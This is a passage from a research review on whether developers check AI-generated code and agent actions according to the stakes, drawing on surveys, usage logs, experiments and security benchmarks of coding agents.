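| Exploratory research and development | 1 of 1 | 0 of 2 |
| Open-source or personal projects | 3 of 3 | 0 of 1 |

All nine developers who worked within their expertise reviewed the diffs, whatever the kind of project, including one who was making a card game. The three who worked outside their expertise did not. If expertise made no difference, the chance that the three who skipped the diffs would be exactly the three working outside their expertise is 1 in 220.

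Familiarity therefore explains these sessions better than stakes do, but the evidence is thin. Nobody did production work outside their expertise, the case that would best separate the two explanations. The paper is also inconsistent about one participant, who was replacing a set of interface components and reviewed the diffs. A table places the task within that person's expertise, but the text places it outside. If the text is right, one of the four developers outside their expertise reviewed the diffs, and the chance of a split this neat rises to 1 in 55. The three who skipped the diffs still kept some control by watching what the agent decided to do, and one used a debugger, a tool for examining a program as it runs.

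Skipping unfamiliar code can be reasonable, because reading it takes longer and finds fewer defects. This raises c, the cost of the check, and lowers d, the chance of finding a defect. Suppose an unfamiliar reader needs $200 of time and finds 10% of defects, while someone who knows the area needs $50 and finds 60%. At the earlier 5% defect rate, the unfamiliar reader's check is worthwhile only if a defect would cost more than $40,000, compared with about $1,667 for the other reader. For the refund function, with its $50,000 loss, the unfamiliar reader's check gains only $50 on average, while a check by a colleague who knows payments would gain $1,450. Developers who don't know an area have good reason not to rely on their own reading, but high-stakes code still needs a reader who does know it.

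Some Anthropic staff used Claude at the edge of their expertise to save time, while others kept to areas they knew so that they could verify its work. One employee gave Claude tasks they had little context for but thought were simple overall. That judgement is risky, because people who know little about an area are badly placed to tell whether a task in it is simple. A security engineer described a proposal from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", which only someone with experience would recognise as a problem.

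### Experience and checking

If familiarity matters, we would expect experienced programmers to check more, and two surveys partly support this. In the 116-person survey reported in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, 25% of respondents said they thoroughly read every line of AI code before running it. The share was between about 10% and 13% in every group with up to seven years' programming experience, 50% among those with 8 to 15 years, and 53% among those with more. The two senior groups had only 26 and 15 members, so the size of the jump is uncertain.

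The other survey, *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026), covers 162 people who said they vibe coded. They were recruited through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, and answered in February 2026. A third were non-developers, a third novices and a third professionals. About 45% of the professionals said they always checked AI code before using it, while the most common answer among novices was "often". Some non-developers said they never checked, but nobody in the other two groups did. All three groups had similar opinions of the code's quality.

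The researchers then estimated the effects of professional status and coding habits together. Each step up the scale of weekly hours spent programming without vibe coding raised the odds of more frequent checking by about 15%. Professional status had no statistically significant effect of its own, but the estimate was imprecise and compatible with a large effect. Current practice at writing code may explain checking better than professional status does, which fits the familiarity explanation.

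More experienced developers don't always report more checking. In Kudriavtseva and colleagues' 2024 survey, 39% of respondents with at least six years' experience said they spent more time on security review of AI code than of their own, compared with 47% of juniors. The difference between experience levels was not statistically significant. Senior developers may already review their own code thoroughly, which would leave less room for an increase. They also tend to be responsible for more important systems, so even a clear difference between experience levels could be due to higher stakes.

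### What "always check" means

Surveys that ask about checking in general produce very different figures. Sonar reports that 48% of developers always check AI code, though it sells code-checking software and so gains from concern about unchecked code. The experienced open-source developers whom Becker and colleagues studied in an early 2025 trial, cited by Huang and colleagues, are at the high end of the range.

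| Who answered | What they said they did | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 116 respondents in Bangladesh, *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* | Read every line thoroughly before running it | 25% |
| 54 professionals who vibe code, Fawzy and colleagues | Always checked before use | About 45% |
| Developers in Sonar's survey | Always checked | 48% |
| Open-source developers in Becker and colleagues' trial | Read every line | 75% |

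The differences probably come as much from the questions and samples as from how people work. Checking can mean reading the code, running it or testing it. The professionals surveyed by Fawzy and colleagues tended to agree that they tested or reviewed AI code carefully, and that they usually ran it once to see if it worked. In the Bangladeshi survey, 73.3% checked code by running it and looking at the output, while 26.7% used unit tests, which check small parts of a program separately.

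These figures can't show whether developers adjust their checking to the stakes. A developer who did so would read the refund function, skip the counting script, and have to say they don't always check. A careless developer who skipped both would give the same answer. The 52% who don't say "always" may therefore have excellent judgement about when to check, or they may have none.

*Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025), an earlier review, covers 101 blog posts, articles and other informal accounts of vibe coding. These contained 132 mentions of quality assurance, the work of making sure that software does what it should. In 48 of the mentions (36%), people skipped it. Another 29% described manual testing or editing, 18% uncritical trust in the code, and 10% asking the AI to check its own work. These percentages are shares of mentions, so they don't show what proportion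 of developers skip checks.

The 36% is a share of mentions, and one article could supply several. The researchers also chose sources that showed signs of vibe coding, including little or no testing, and left out accounts of experienced developers who supervised the tool and did not skip checks. Skipped checks are therefore more common in the sample than among developers in general. The review is better evidence of how people go without checks than of how many do. Some treated a program that ran without errors as correct, and others pasted each error message back into the tool that had caused the error.

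### What developers can't report about themselves

Developers can misjudge their own work even when they answer honestly. In the trial by Becker and colleagues, 16 experienced open-source developers estimated that AI had made them 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have changed a great deal since early 2025, but developers who misjudge their speed may also misjudge how thoroughly they check code. Answers can also change within weeks. Fawzy and colleagues asked people twice, about four weeks apart, whether they were non-developers, novices or professionals, and 25 of the 96 whose answers they could match chose a different group the second time.

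Developers also have reasons to present themselves as careful, because colleagues and employers expect it and the researchers interviewing them may seem to as well. This could partly explain why, in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, respondents who reported reading code more carefully also reported accepting fewer bugs, with a correlation of −0.53 on a scale from −1 to 1. Careful reading may prevent bugs, or, as the researchers suggest, people who think of themselves as conscientious may give flattering answers to both questions.

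Watching developers work helps test what they say, though being watched may also change what they do. In the same project's observed sessions, three developers, each with two years' experience, read every generated file before running anything. Two others judged the application almost entirely by how it looked and behaved on screen, without reading its source code. When the researchers asked participants to explain, fix or change part of what they had just built, those two couldn't find the relevant code. Everyone was building a practice application that stored its data in a browser or a simple file, so the sessions don't show how they would treat a live payment system.

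One participant in the observations accepted code for a reason unrelated to the stakes. He doubted the output but kept it because he had already paid for the tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge, and he planned to fix any bug later. Discarding the code would not have recovered the money, so under the expected-loss rule he should have ignored that cost.

Even honest developers can't report the defects they missed while reading. In the Bangladeshi survey, 44.8% said they read AI code but expected to miss subtle errors. That answer is more informative than "I always check" because it indicates that their review doesn't catch every defect, but it doesn't show what share they miss. A developer reviewing code in an unfamiliar language and one reviewing a system they had worked on for years could both truthfully say they read every line, but the second would probably find many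 more defects.

Interviews and surveys are also poor ways to measure promotion. Developers can describe what they expected of a prototype when they accepted it, but they may never learn that a colleague later built on it. The developer who let an agent run wild on a demonstration, for example, may not know whether that code is still running.

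## Do developers act on the stakes?

Tool logs record what developers accepted, regardless of what they remember or want a researcher to think. The most direct comparison of logs with developers' own accounts comes from a Google study, *Identifying the Factors that Influence Trust in AI Code Completion* (Brown, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first interviewed 12 Google developers for an hour each. The developers said they trusted AI more on simple tasks and less on complex or sensitive ones, and one preferred to keep control of anything critical. They also said their trust depended on the quality of the suggestions and on how familiar they were with the programming language and the tool. The researchers then looked for the same influences in the logs.

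### A million suggestions at Google

The researchers sampled about 1 million multi-line code completions that 59,000 Google developers had seen, each belonging to a change that the developer eventually made. They matched 85% of these completions to entries in the company's issue tracker, where staff give each piece of work a type, such as a bug fix, and a priority from P0 (most urgent) to P4.

Developers with urgent issues may also be more senior, make larger changes or use different languages, so raw acceptance rates would mix the effects of these factors. Brown and colleagues used a logistic regression, which suits a yes-or-no outcome such as acceptance. It estimates how the likelihood of acceptance varies with one factor while holding the other measured factors constant. They gave each developer a separate baseline, because some people accept far more than others, and allowed for changes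 over time.

The results are odds ratios. The odds of acceptance are the number of suggestions accepted divided by the number rejected, so a developer who accepts 30 of 100 suggestions has odds of 30/70, or about 0.43. An odds ratio is the number those odds are multiplied by when a factor is present, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. A ratio of 0.79 would lower this developer's odds to 0.34, which reduces the acceptance rate from 30% to about 25%.

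The last column of this table applies each ratio to an illustrative starting acceptance rate of 30%, which is not Google's figure.

| Factor | Compared with | Odds ratio | Acceptance if it starts at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified skill in the language | No certification | 1.31 | 36% |
| Very large change | Small change | 1.15 | 33% |
| Priority P4 | No issue information | 1.05 | 31% |
| Priority P0, P1 or P2 | No issue information | 1.00 to 1.02 | 30% |
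| Priority P3 | No issue information | 0.95 | 29% |
| Very small change | Small change | 0.87 | 27% |
| Internal cleanup | No issue information | 0.85 | 27% |
| Test file | Any other file | 0.79 | 25% |

Priority did not predict acceptance. The ratios do not rise or fall steadily with urgency; the lowest is for P3 and the highest is for P4. A small sample does not explain this, because the 95% confidence interval for P0, a range that allows for chance variation, is narrow. It runs from 0.97 to 1.03, or 29% to 31% acceptance in the table's terms. The interval for P3 just excludes 1, but a few of the dozens of estimates will do so by chance, and the result was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for this.

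The factors that did predict acceptance don't follow the stakes either. Acceptance was lower for tests and internal cleanup, even though a faulty test rarely harms a customer directly and developers would probably call cleanup low-stakes. It was higher in very large changes, where there are more places to miss a fault. The researchers suggest that a developer writing a test or a small fix already has a few specific lines in mind, so a long suggestion is less useful. If so, acceptance mostly measures how well a suggestion fits the developer's plan.

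Certification in a language had the largest ratio of all. Google certifies developers in a language's style rules after a lengthy review process, and changes by uncertified developers need approval from someone certified. Brown and colleagues think certified developers may recognise the house style in the suggestions, because Google trained the tool on code that follows it. People who know a language well can also tell quickly whether a suggestion is right. One interviewee had very little trust in C++ suggestions because they couldn't evaluate them.

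That interviewee reacted differently from the developers Huang and colleagues watched working outside their expertise. Those developers kept agents' code without reading the diffs. The type of tool may explain the difference. A developer who is unsure about a few suggested lines can keep typing, but one who rejects an agent's whole change has to do the task some other way, perhaps in a language they barely know.

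Interviewees had also called familiarity with the tool important, but in the logs, seeing about 100 more suggestions raised the odds of acceptance by only 2%. Familiarity with the code itself made no practical difference, whether the researchers measured it by file or by project.

### Is priority a measure of stakes?

Issue priority is a doubtful measure of the stakes, because low-priority changes can still be harmful. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that priority may not capture what developers mean by "critical", and give the example of a top-priority feature with no urgent deadline.

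Priority is a poor measure of potential harm, so it can hide a large difference in how often developers accept suggestions. Suppose they accept 20% of suggestions in code that could do serious harm and 30% elsewhere, and that 30% of urgent changes touch such code, compared with 20% of other changes. They would then accept 27% of suggestions on urgent work and 28% on other work, an odds ratio of 0.95. That is within the range Brown and colleagues found for priority, so their result is compatible with developers paying close attention to harm.

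Acceptance also doesn't show how much a developer checked, and the researchers did not trace what happened to suggestions after developers accepted them. If developers take extra care after accepting a suggestion, the logs would not show it, and the interviewees could all have described themselves accurately.

The sample also leaves out the most disposable code. It includes only suggestions that belonged to an eventual code change, so the script that counted repeat customers would not have been included. Google also reviews all its production code for style, and an author who expects a reviewer may reasonably leave some of the checking to them. The study therefore compares more and less urgent work inside a company with strict habits, and provides little evidence of how the same people treat a prototype.

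The regression may understate any real effect of stakes. If developers on a payments team accept less AI-generated code than their colleagues in all their work, much of that caution shows up in their individual baselines. If they split risky work into very small changes, the caution shows up as an effect of size. The findings are correlations from a single company and predate the widespread use of coding agents.

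Later evidence on completions suggests that habit plays a large part. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 66,329 suggestions from a large technology company. Developers and projects that had accepted more in the past kept accepting more, and suggestions were accepted more often when they arrived at longer intervals. Using such features, the researchers predicted whether a developer would accept a suggestion before it appeared, and were right 92% of the time on a balanced set of accepted and rejected suggestions. None of the features measured the harm the code could do. A project's past acceptance could partly reflect its stakes, if teams on sensitive systems accept less, but it could equally reflect how well the tool handles that project's code.

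### Approving what an agent does

Someone who uses a coding agent supervises its actions as well as its code. The agent may ask for permission before it runs a command or edits a file. A wrongly approved command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code, so even a careful reading of the diff would miss it.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts, and 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses them. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Approving 97% of requests would be sensible if nearly all of them were harmless, and Anthropic thinks most are routine.

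In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced the text of one prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

In the expected-loss rule, d is about 14% for a quick look at a permission prompt, far below the 60% assumed for reading code. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what, and they worked in a test environment where none of their own projects were at risk. A developer whose own database was in danger might look more carefully. Anthropic also published the result to support its decision to replace manual approval with an automated check.

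Many developers say they adjust their checking to the stakes. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of these, 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. But 33.6% said they had grown less careful over time, and 20.6% approved requests by default. One interviewee, who had three hours to deliver something, described testing the result and shipping it without reading any of the code. Deadlines leave less time for checking, and code due that soon is rarely a throwaway script.

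A more detailed survey found only a modest difference in how closely developers reviewed risky and less risky actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers in August and September 2026 how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review. The share who often did so was lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files, at 21%, and highest for using the internet or other outside services, at 36%. Of all respondents, 64% often approved at least one kind without close review.

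Developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, reported more unreviewed approvals than other developers for six of the seven kinds of action. They should have reported fewer if developers matched their checking to the stakes. Respondents who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were also more likely to approve at least one kind of action often without reading it (70%, compared with 43% of the rest). This difference remained after controlling for how often and how long people had used agents.

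The pattern could also arise because some respondents tick boxes freely, and so report working on more kinds of system, knowing of more incidents and approving more actions. Safety-critical teams may run their agents in isolated environments where a bad command does little damage. Even so, the pattern does not support the idea that people in high-stakes jobs supervise agents more closely.

Developers who reviewed an agent's code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving its actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, developers who inspected diffs less often approved four kinds of risky action without reading them, including destructive commands and changes to production settings.

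Wu and colleagues also asked how much independence developers gave agents in 11 activities, from documentation to security work. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in the ratings, and differences between activities for 2.1%. Still, 39% of respondents gave agents a high level of independence in security and compliance work, compared with 53% in testing. The rest of the variation in ratings could include developers adjusting to the task in their own ways, so some may closely match independence to the stakes without changing the averages.

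### What agent logs show about risk

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) also reports a shift away from manual approval over time, based on Claude Code logs. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have replaced approving every step with watching and stepping in, which may be better or worse supervision, depending on how quickly the agent can do something irreversible.

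The same research examined nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Under the expected-loss rule, people should be more involved in complex tasks if complexity makes mistakes more likely, although approving each step also takes more time when there are more steps.

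Anthropic had Claude score the risk and autonomy of each action from 1 to 10, then averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while routine checks that a system was running scored 1.1 and 8.0. Anthropic chose these examples from the extremes of each scale, so they are weak evidence that people allow less autonomy for riskier actions. Few groups scored high on both risk and autonomy, but that would happen even if people ignored risk, because nearly all the actions were low-risk.

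None of these logs separates throwaway code from code that people keep. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, but the company could not tell whether anyone used the code or discarded it. It estimated what each task would cost on a freelance marketplace, but price, like priority, doesn't measure how much harm faulty code could do. At every price level, people with more expertise in a task got more work out of each instruction, with about 12 actions for an expert and 5 for a novice.

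Usage data will also become harder to interpret. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making automatic approval the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans, so a session without manual approval may now reflect the default setting rather than a user's choice to skip approval.

### Experiments that raised the stakes

In an experiment, unlike in logs, researchers can change the stakes and keep everything else the same. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of being right, much as they would under the expected-loss rule. On this view, people who accept a wrong answer are often choosing to save effort.

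Participants looked for the exit of a maze while a simulated AI suggested one, sometimes wrongly. In the experiment on stakes, 114 people each earned a bonus of 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. Half of the participants saw only the AI's answer. The other half also saw its proposed route drawn on the maze, so they could spot a route that went through a wall.

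People accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was 50 cents than when it was 1 cent. The estimated difference was 0.93, with a 95% range of 0.41 to 1.46. The study's estimates are too large to be differences in proportions and are probably logarithms of odds ratios. If so, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were about 2.5 times as high with the smaller bonus, and about 12 times as high without the drawn route as with it. Drawing the route, which made answers easier to check, therefore had a larger effect than raising the bonus fiftyfold. In another of the experiments, 15 people saw the part of a route beyond a wall in a different colour, and none of them accepted a wrong answer.

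Two later studies also found that money reduces reliance. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), reliance meant accepting the AI's suggestion without trying to solve the problem, and both payment schemes tested reduced it. Reliance fell as intended on problems where people did better than the AI, but it also fell where the AI did better, from 73% to 30% under one scheme and to 52% under the other. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants asked for AI advice less often when money depended on their answers.

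The engineers Wang and colleagues interviewed in 2022 similarly kept Copilot away from important code. Avoiding a tool protects against its mistakes, but developers lose its help and still make their own mistakes.

In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2025) found the opposite effect. Participants diagnosed a made-up disease in pictures of creatures built from blocks, with help from an AI that was wrong on 12 of 40 cases. One group, of 24, heard that the disease was mild and that they could lose a £1.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 75%. The other, of 28, heard that it was life-threatening and that they could lose £4.50 if their accuracy fell below 90%. The second group took longer over each decision but was no more accurate, and accepted more of the AI's wrong diagnoses.

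When participants had been right without the AI and it then gave a wrong diagnosis, taking longer to decide roughly tripled the low-stakes group's odds of sticking to the right answer. It made almost no difference in the high-stakes group. Johnson suggests that the pictures left people unsure of their own judgement and that pressure then pushed them towards the AI.

The result comes from 52 people, and the two groups rated the diagnoses as similarly important, so the second group may not have felt that more was at stake. The difference in tasks may still explain the conflict with the maze experiment. People can check a maze solution by tracing the route to the exit, but they may learn nothing more by looking longer at an ambiguous picture. A developer reading payment code in an unfamiliar language may be closer to Johnson's participants than to someone solving a maze. High stakes could then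 make the developer slower and more worried but no better at finding the fault.

All these experiments involved small sums, and a wrong answer cost only the participant money. Engineers' mistakes can have worse consequences, from a night of repairs to a customer losing their savings, and high enough stakes may change behaviour in ways that a 50-cent bonus can't.

### The missing experiment on code

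No published experiment appears to have varied the stakes of a code change and measured how closely developers checked the AI's work. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025) is one of the nearest. In that experiment, 173 programmers first tried to solve a JavaScript problem alone, then received an AI solution with or without explanatory comments. The researchers measured adoption by how similar the final code was to the AI's version, which is better than counting keystrokes because it includes later edits. Comments significantly affected adoption, regardless of the programmer's expertise. But every participant was solving a practice problem, and nothing suggested that a fault would matter more in one case than another.

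An experiment on stakes could give professional developers identical AI-written changes with planted faults. Half would be told that the code was for a demonstration that the company would delete on Friday, and half that it would handle customers' payments. Because both groups would review the same code, the experiment would separate the importance of the work from its difficulty, which the interviews do not. Developers would lose part of a bonus for each fault they let through, and far more in the payments group, which would give them some reason to take the stated stakes seriously.

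The researchers would need to record what developers did after accepting the code, including which files they opened, how long they read, which tests they ran and how many faults they found. Salerno and colleagues cite a study that already used eye tracking on developers reviewing code labelled as AI-written, and it found that what the reviewers said they intended to do differed from what they did. Half the participants in each group should know the language well and half should not. That would show whether high stakes lead developers to find more faults in code written in a language they don't know well, or only to spend longer on it.

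The study would need a larger sample than Johnson's. If half of the developers let a planted fault through in the demonstration and 35% did so in the payments code, the researchers would need about 170 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing familiarity as well would require more people, although each participant could check several changes.

Another group would accept the code believing it was for a demonstration. An hour later, a message would tell them that the company had decided to release it to customers on Monday. The researchers would then count how many went back and read the code.

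## How often is accepted AI code wrong or insecure?

Going back to read code written for a demonstration is worthwhile only if the code is reasonably likely to be faulty. The expected-loss examples used an invented 5% chance of a consequential defect, and nobody seems to have measured the actual chance for code that developers accept unread. Studies of public repositories count faults that people later found, while benchmarks test for faults that people might never notice. The benchmarks give much higher figures, partly because their tasks involve code in which security mistakes are easy to make.

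### Faults that people found after the merge

The closest real-world figure to the invented 5% comes from *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), which followed 4,505 merged pull requests from coding agents for 30 days. A later change looked like a fix for 22.9% of them. The researchers verified a fix for 4.5%, compared with 2.6% of human pull requests in the same repositories. Half of the fixes came within the first week.

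The 4.5% figure is probably too low for unread code. It leaves out faults that nobody found within a month, and all of this code had already passed whatever checks the projects made before merging. But some of the fixes may have corrected trivial errors.

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, traced the lines added to 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026 and recorded which later edits changed or deleted them. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the lines written by AI agents and 2.7% of the human lines. After adjusting for project and file type, they estimated that bug fixes changed agents' lines at a 51% higher rate than human lines, with a 95% range of 6% to 116%. Some of the code counted as human probably had AI help that left no trace, which would make the measured difference smaller.

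The difference may also depend on how researchers identify bug fixes. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) applied the designs of five published studies to one set of repositories. Agent code seemed to need more corrective work, as Xia and Miller had found, under some methods of classifying later edits but not others. Language models' labels matched those of human judges about as well as the judges' labels matched each other, while rules that search for words such as "fix" did much worse.

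Agents also differ in how often their merged code appears to be undone. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed 26,283 pull requests, opened between December 2024 and July 2025, for 90 days after they were merged. Messages on later edits suggested that someone was undoing a change after 11.5% of human pull requests, 6.1% of those from OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those from Devin, an agent that takes tasks from a team and works on them alone. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were close to the human rate, between 10.5% and 12.5%.

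Kraishan searched only the file that each pull request changed most, so an edit that undid someone else's work in that file could also count. The true rates are therefore probably lower. Codex's advantage may partly reflect where people used it, because its pull requests came from many repositories not in the human sample.

For ordinary open-source changes, 5% is therefore a reasonable rough figure for faults that people notice and fix soon after a merge. It doesn't include faults that nobody notices. The evidence that agents do worse than people is mixed, and the difference is modest where it appears.

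### Why code can work and still be insecure

Suppose an AI tool adds a page to an online shop where customers can look up an order. The page checks that the customer has logged in, finds the order by its number, and shows the items and delivery address. It doesn't check that the order belongs to that customer, so any customer could open a stranger's order and read the address. A functional test, which checks that the software does what it should, logs in as a customer, places an order and opens the page. The order appears, so the test passes. Customers who look up their own orders see nothing wrong either, so nobody reports a bug.

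Unlike a functional test, which usually confirms that something permitted happens, a security test confirms that something forbidden doesn't happen, so its author has to think of the forbidden thing first. For example, everybody knows that a shop's customers should see only their own orders, so nobody writes it in the request. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), which covers six leading agents and 450 tasks, the agents almost never secured code against weaknesses that depended on an unstated policy.

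Sometimes even a test with a malicious input can't distinguish safe code from unsafe code. *DualGauge* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) shows two programs that receive an unsafe file path, return nothing and finish normally. One rejects the path immediately, while the other tries to open the file and happens to fail. A test that compares only the output would pass both.

In a benchmark task in the Django web framework, Claude 4 Sonnet wrote a password-checking function that passed its functional tests but in some cases answered faster for an account that existed than for one that didn't. An attacker could use that difference to find out which usernames are real, but a developer who tried logging in would see nothing wrong.

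### Benchmarks that test for both

A program that does nothing is never vulnerable, as *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) notes, so a benchmark has to check that the same code both works and is secure. The Django task comes from SusVibes, a benchmark that Zhao, Wang and colleagues built from 186 features of open-source Python projects (*Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, 2025). Developers had originally written each feature with a security flaw and later fixed it. The researchers took the version before the fix, removed the feature, and had an AI agent write a request that described what the feature should do but left out the security issue. The agents being tested also received a general reminder to consider security.

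Each agent wrote the feature inside the full project, where the reference solutions average 175 lines. The researchers then ran the project's functional tests and the tests for the original flaw. SWE-agent, a research agent, running Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code most often, on 57% of the tasks. Its code was both working and secure on only 11.8% of the tasks, so about four in five of its working solutions had a security flaw.

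Models have improved a great deal since then. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) runs SusVibes with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The security company Endor Labs maintains an extended version of SusVibes with 200 tasks and publishes the scores in its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Robert Haynes, Endor Labs, 2026) reports the results for models the company tested up to September 2026.

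| Agent and model | Tested by | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude 4 Sonnet | Zhao and colleagues | 41.4% | 5.9% | 14% |
| Claude Code, Claude 4 Sonnet | Endor Labs | 45.3% | 6.1% | 13% |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* | 93.0% | 28.5% | 31% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | Haynes | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
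| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | Haynes | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | Haynes | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

Endor Labs sells a security product for coding agents, so it gains when agents score badly, but its figures don't look slanted. Its security scores were higher than Zhao and colleagues' for three of the five combinations of agent and model that both tested, and lower for the other two.

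Some security scores may be too high. Luca Compagna of Endor Labs (June 2026) reported that some models had memorized the published fix for a flaw or found traces of it in the files they were working with. The company then re-evaluated its results. A developer's own new feature has no published fix, so models wouldn't have this help when writing it.

A person wrote every SusVibes feature insecurely the first time, so the benchmark can't show that agents are less secure than people. It also doesn't give the chance of a flaw in a typical change, since most changes touch nothing an attacker would want. It applies to code such as logins, permissions and the handling of files from strangers, where a 5% defect rate is far too low an estimate. If 57% of working changes have a flaw, as with Fable 5.1, a $50 check that catches 60% of flaws is worthwhile once a flaw would cost more than about $146.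 At a 5% defect rate, that threshold is $1,667. Someone reading the code would probably catch fewer than 60% of flaws as subtle as the one in Django.

Asking for secure code helps, but it can make the code less likely to work. When Zhao and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet list the likely weaknesses before it started, the share of all tasks with secure code rose from 11.8% to 14.5%, and the share with working code fell from 57% to 50%. When the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 was given a security instruction in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), more of its code was secure but less of it worked, and the share that was both rose only from 86.7% to 87.9%.

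### What has changed since Copilot's early days

*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) summarises the best-known early measurement, a 2022 study by Pearce and colleagues. They gave GitHub Copilot 89 scenarios designed around dangerous kinds of weakness, and about 40% of the 1,689 programs it produced were vulnerable. Because the scenarios were chosen for their risk and the tool completed code in the editor, the 40% figure doesn't describe AI code in general, though people still cite it as if it did.

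Newer models write working code far more often, but the security of that code has improved more slowly. In Endor's tests with Claude Code, the share of working solutions that were also secure rose from 13% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 43% for Fable 5.1. More than half of Fable 5.1's working solutions still had the security flaw.

Companies that sell code-checking tools publish several of the most quoted figures. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a finding by Wessling that 45% of AI-generated samples failed security tests and that newer and larger models did no better. Wessling works for Veracode, which sells vulnerability scanners, and his claim about newer models no longer fits the results on SusVibes tasks. CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, also has a commercial interest in the comparisons it publishes between AI and human code.

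### Security warnings in real projects

Scans of real projects find flaws much less often than the benchmarks do. Kraishan searched the lines added in 8,933 pull requests for eight suspicious patterns, such as a password written directly into the code. He found at least one in 2.9% of the pull requests written by agents and 4.6% of those written by humans.

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, ran code-checking tools on the files before and after each of 302,579 commits (saved sets of edits) that carried the name of Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin. The commits came from 6,299 public repositories, and about 9.1% of them introduced at least one problem. Most problems concerned style or upkeep, such as unused variables. A security warning was introduced in 1.7% of commits, and an error such as a variable that doesn't exist in 0.5%. The researchers had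 no human commits for comparison. When they inspected 99 flagged problems by hand, about 86% were genuine.

*Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) gives a higher figure for an older collection of code. About 12% of 7,703 GitHub files that credited an AI tool had at least one identifiable vulnerability. ChatGPT had written more than nine in ten of the files. A whole file also has more room for a flaw than a single commit.

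Researchers disagree about whether agents or people trigger more warnings. Xia and Miller found 1.14 times as many security warnings per line in agents' code as in human code, and 1.51 times as many serious ones. Kraishan reached a different result by counting pull requests with any warning at all, using a short list of patterns on code from before August 2025, most of it from Codex. Xia and Miller used a much broader scanner on code from a later and longer period, so their result is probably the better guide to recent agents, though it still depends on what a scanner can recognise.

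None of these scanners would reliably detect the missing ownership check on the shop's order page, because they mostly look for suspicious code rather than for omissions. The scans therefore undercount flaws, while SusVibes overstates how often flaws occur in everyday work.

### People building with and without AI

Agents work alone in the benchmarks, but developers can reject or repair what a tool gives them. In a 2023 user study by Perry and colleagues, participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code on security-related tasks than those without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. However, the assistant was much weaker than current models, and Kraishan notes that another user study from the same period reached partly conflicting conclusions.

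A more recent experiment, however, found no significant difference in security between its groups. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) assigned 159 developers, recruited through the freelancing site Upwork, to the free version of Google's Gemini, the paid version, or no AI. Participants with more programming experience wrote more secure code.

The groups were too small for that result to rule out a difference due to AI. If each submission counted as either secure or not, the experiment, with about 53 people in each group, would have had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as that between 50% and 76%. It could easily have missed a smaller one. The effect of experience fits the evidence that developers check code best in areas they know, but it doesn't show how the participants checked their code.

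### Are faults rarer in small, simple tasks?

Developers who check small changes lightly assume that the tool makes fewer mistakes on them, which is partly true. *BaxBench* (2025) has 392 tasks in which a model writes the server side of an application. The scores of 11 models from early 2025 fell as the tasks grew more complex. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, wrote working, secure code for 35% of the tasks.

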